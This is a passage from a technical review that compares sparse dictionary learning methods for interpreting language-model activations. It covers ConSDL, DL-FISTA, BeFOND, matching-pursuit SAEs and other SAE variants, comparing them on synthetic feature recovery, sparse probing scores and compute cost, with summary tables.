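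None of this tests absorption. In the two-feature toy model, the correct dictionary and the fully absorbing one are both stationary points for ConSDL. With either dictionary, FISTA picks latents that can reconstruct the input exactly, and the refit removes the shrinkage, so no residual remains to change the dictionary. The similarity penalty doesn't help, because the absorbing parent and child latents never fire together. ConSDL does remove the L1 penalty's direct effect on the columns, but whether it learns an absorbing dictionary on hierarchical data is an open question.

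### Why ConSDL recovers 12,288 features when DL-FISTA failed at 5,000

DL-FISTA, the method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, also alternates between FISTA codes and dictionary updates. The two experiments differ in almost everything else:

| | DL-FISTA | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 5,000 | 12,288 |
| Training inputs | 5,000 | 1,000,000, used five times |
| Features active per input | 10 | 60 on average |
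| Inputs containing an average feature | 10 | about 4,900 |
| Strengths of active features | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Mostly between 0.6 and 1.6 |
| Refitting after FISTA | No | Yes |
| Penalty on similar active columns | No | Yes |

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. An average feature appeared in nearly 500 times as many inputs for ConSDL, and DL-FISTA had improved sharply with more data on the 100-feature problem.

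The feature strengths in ConSDL also helped, because hardly any were weaker than 0.1. When strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, a tenth of active features are weaker than 0.1, and a penalty of λ = 0.1 would set their activations to zero even if they appeared alone. At the average strength of 0.5, the same penalty removes a fifth of a lone feature's activation.

With 60 features active per input instead of 10, each input helps train more dictionary columns, but the codes are harder to find. Barin-Pacela and colleagues fitted a rule of thumb that recovering k active features out of m takes about 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions, which is about 640 for 60 active features out of 12,288. Choi and colleagues had 768, only 20% more, so a large surplus of dimensions doesn't explain ConSDL's success.

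But more data may not be enough. Choi and colleagues tried to include DL-FISTA in their comparison but could not get stable results in their settings. On Pythia-160M, FISTA codes without refitting left most of the latents permanently inactive. So ConSDL's additions probably matter as well, at least on real activations. Running ConSDL on 5,000 inputs and removing its additions one by one on the synthetic data would show how much they matter, but neither paper reports these experiments.

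### BeFOND: probabilities instead of strengths

Vafaii and colleagues call their encoder-free method BeFOND. It treats each latent as either present or absent and computes a probability r_i that it is present. With noise of unit variance and the standard weighting of the prior, the probabilities settle where the log-odds u_i satisfy

u_i = u_0i + d'_i·(x − Σ r_j d'_j) − ½‖d'_i‖², with the sum over all other latents j

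The first term is the prior log-odds. The second is the evidence left after subtracting what the other latents already explain, which implements explaining away.

In one example, two features are 60 degrees apart, with columns of length 3 and a prior probability of 10% each, and the input is exactly the second feature. When neither latent accounts for any of the input yet, the first latent's evidence is 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, so its probability stays at 10%, while the second latent's probability rises to 91%. Once the second latent accounts for most of the input, the first latent's probability drops to 0.2%.

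The dictionary update then corrects for the slow learning of rare features. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of inference steps, because the gradient doesn't have to pass back through them.

Vafaii and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, BeFOND recovers the dictionary and detects rare features better than one-pass SAEs, and that its advantage grows as features overlap more. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it outperformed all the SAEs they compared it with at sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. BeFOND kept improving as they widened the dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off.

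At the largest width, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAEs at sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for those SAEs. BeFOND uses more compute per token because each inference step multiplies by the dictionary and by its transpose, which takes about as much compute as a pass through an ordinary SAE. But even at 100 steps per token, inference over 6 million tokens would take less than a tenth of the arithmetic needed to pass 8 billion tokens through an SAE once.

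The comparison doesn't show that 6 million tokens suffice to learn 524,000 directions. A feature present on one token in a million would have appeared about six times. The probing tasks use broad concepts, for which far fewer well-learned columns could be enough.

Binary latents also fit features badly when their strength varies while they are present. If a feature has strength 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the best single column has length 1, and the reconstruction is off by 0.5 every time. BeFOND can add a second latent along the same direction, but then two latents represent one feature. Anyone who needs to know how strongly a feature is present should check for latents that share a direction.

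### Do better codes help with practical tasks?

Sparse probing is the usual test on language models, and here the record of per-sample methods is mixed.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the full codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, classifiers using DL-FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for TopK SAE codes and 95.6% for raw activations. DL-FISTA codes gave higher accuracy than TopK codes on every dataset, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and higher accuracy than raw activations on six of the eight.

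On Pythia-70M, average classifier accuracy was 92.4% for DL-FISTA and 92.2% for both the SAE and the raw activations. (The caption of the table with these numbers names Gemma-2-2B by mistake.) The 0.2-point difference is about the size of the variation between seeds for the raw activations, and the SAE was not a strong baseline because it had trained on only 50,000 tokens. The classifiers could use every latent, so better accuracy shows that the codes preserve more information but doesn't show that any single direction is right.

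Choi and colleagues' test is closer to that question, because it allows only the best one or five latents. The language scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, but the CLIP scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Method | Pythia-160M, one latent | Pythia-160M, five | GPT-2 small, one | GPT-2 small, five | CLIP, one | CLIP, five |
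|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

MP-SAEs were competitive with standard SAEs on CLIP but did worse on both language models. ConSDL did about as well as the standard designs. LocA-SAE, which Sun, Wang and Hu designed as a compromise between a shared encoder and per-sample inference, also scored below standard SAEs on some probes.

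Iterative inference is unlikely to improve every downstream score. BeFOND's results are the strongest evidence for it so far, but that method also changes the latents and the learning rule, so we can't attribute the gain to the codes alone. The evidence for ConSDL is that it learns more repeatable directions with roughly the same probing accuracy.

### What the compute buys

Choi and colleagues timed the methods on one H100 GPU. These are the times per token for Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, about 128 of them active, leaving out the language model itself:

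| Method | Training, microseconds | Inference, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| TopK | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| iSAE | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| BatchTopK | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Matryoshka | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| MP-SAE | 7.14 | 31.06 |
| ConSDL | 10.45 | 8.22 |

Training on the 500 million tokens used in the experiments takes about 8 minutes for a ReLU SAE and 87 minutes for ConSDL. The extra time is manageable at this scale. The slowdown is greater after training, because ConSDL has no encoder. Analysing each activation takes nearly 60 times as long as with a ReLU SAE, and over 200 times as long with an MP-SAE.

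The computation required also grows with the size of the language model. A one-pass encoder with 131,072 latents for activations of 4,096 entries takes about 1.1 billion operations per token. At the same ratio as in Choi and colleagues' measurements, ConSDL would take about 74 billion, more than four times the roughly 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter language model needs to process the token. Choi and colleagues tested only models with 768-dimensional activations and leave larger ones to future work. DL-FISTA was about as fast as an SAE up to 1,000 latents. Above that, its running time rose to as much as 6,000 seconds.

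One way to limit compute is to use per-sample codes only where they matter. A researcher who wants to steer with a few directions needs the dictionary but no codes after training. A researcher studying particular prompts can run FISTA on those and search the rest of the corpus with an encoder that takes less compute.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Error it addresses | What remains or gets worse | Evidence | Cost |
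|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated encoder | Shrinkage | Interference between features | Language models | Up to 50% more compute per training step |
| Higher L0 | Mixing from too few active latents | Some latents go wrong if L0 is too high | Toy models, two language models | Several training runs to choose L0 |
| More latents | Hedging | Absorption increases | Toy models, language models | Grows with width |
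| Tied weights | Absorption in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs | Hedging stays; columns of overlapping features tilt | Toy calculations | None; saves parameters |
| Restricted-isometry penalty (iSAE) | Columns too similar to tell codes apart | Can push correct columns apart | Slightly better column agreement, poor synthetic recovery | Little extra training time |
| Matryoshka losses | Absorption | Hedging increases | Toy calculations; lower recovery on features without a hierarchy | About 44% more training time than BatchTopK |
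| MLP encoder | Interference | May fail on new combinations | Synthetic data, early GPT-2 result | A few times the encoder's compute |
| FISTA after training | Encoder error | Wrong columns stay wrong | Large gains only with an accurate dictionary | Tens of times the encoder's compute |
| Matching pursuit (MP-SAE) | Interference | Strengths biased; fails with rare features | Strong on equally common features, weak language probes | 7 times the training time of a ReLU SAE, over 200 times the inference time |
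| ConSDL | Encoder error, shrinkage, duplicates | Absorption untested | Near-perfect synthetic recovery, modest gains on language models | 11 times the training time of a ReLU SAE, nearly 60 times the inference time |
| BeFOND | Interference, slow learning of rare features | Variable strengths fit badly | Synthetic data, strong results on Gemma-2-2B | Many inference steps per token, far fewer tokens |
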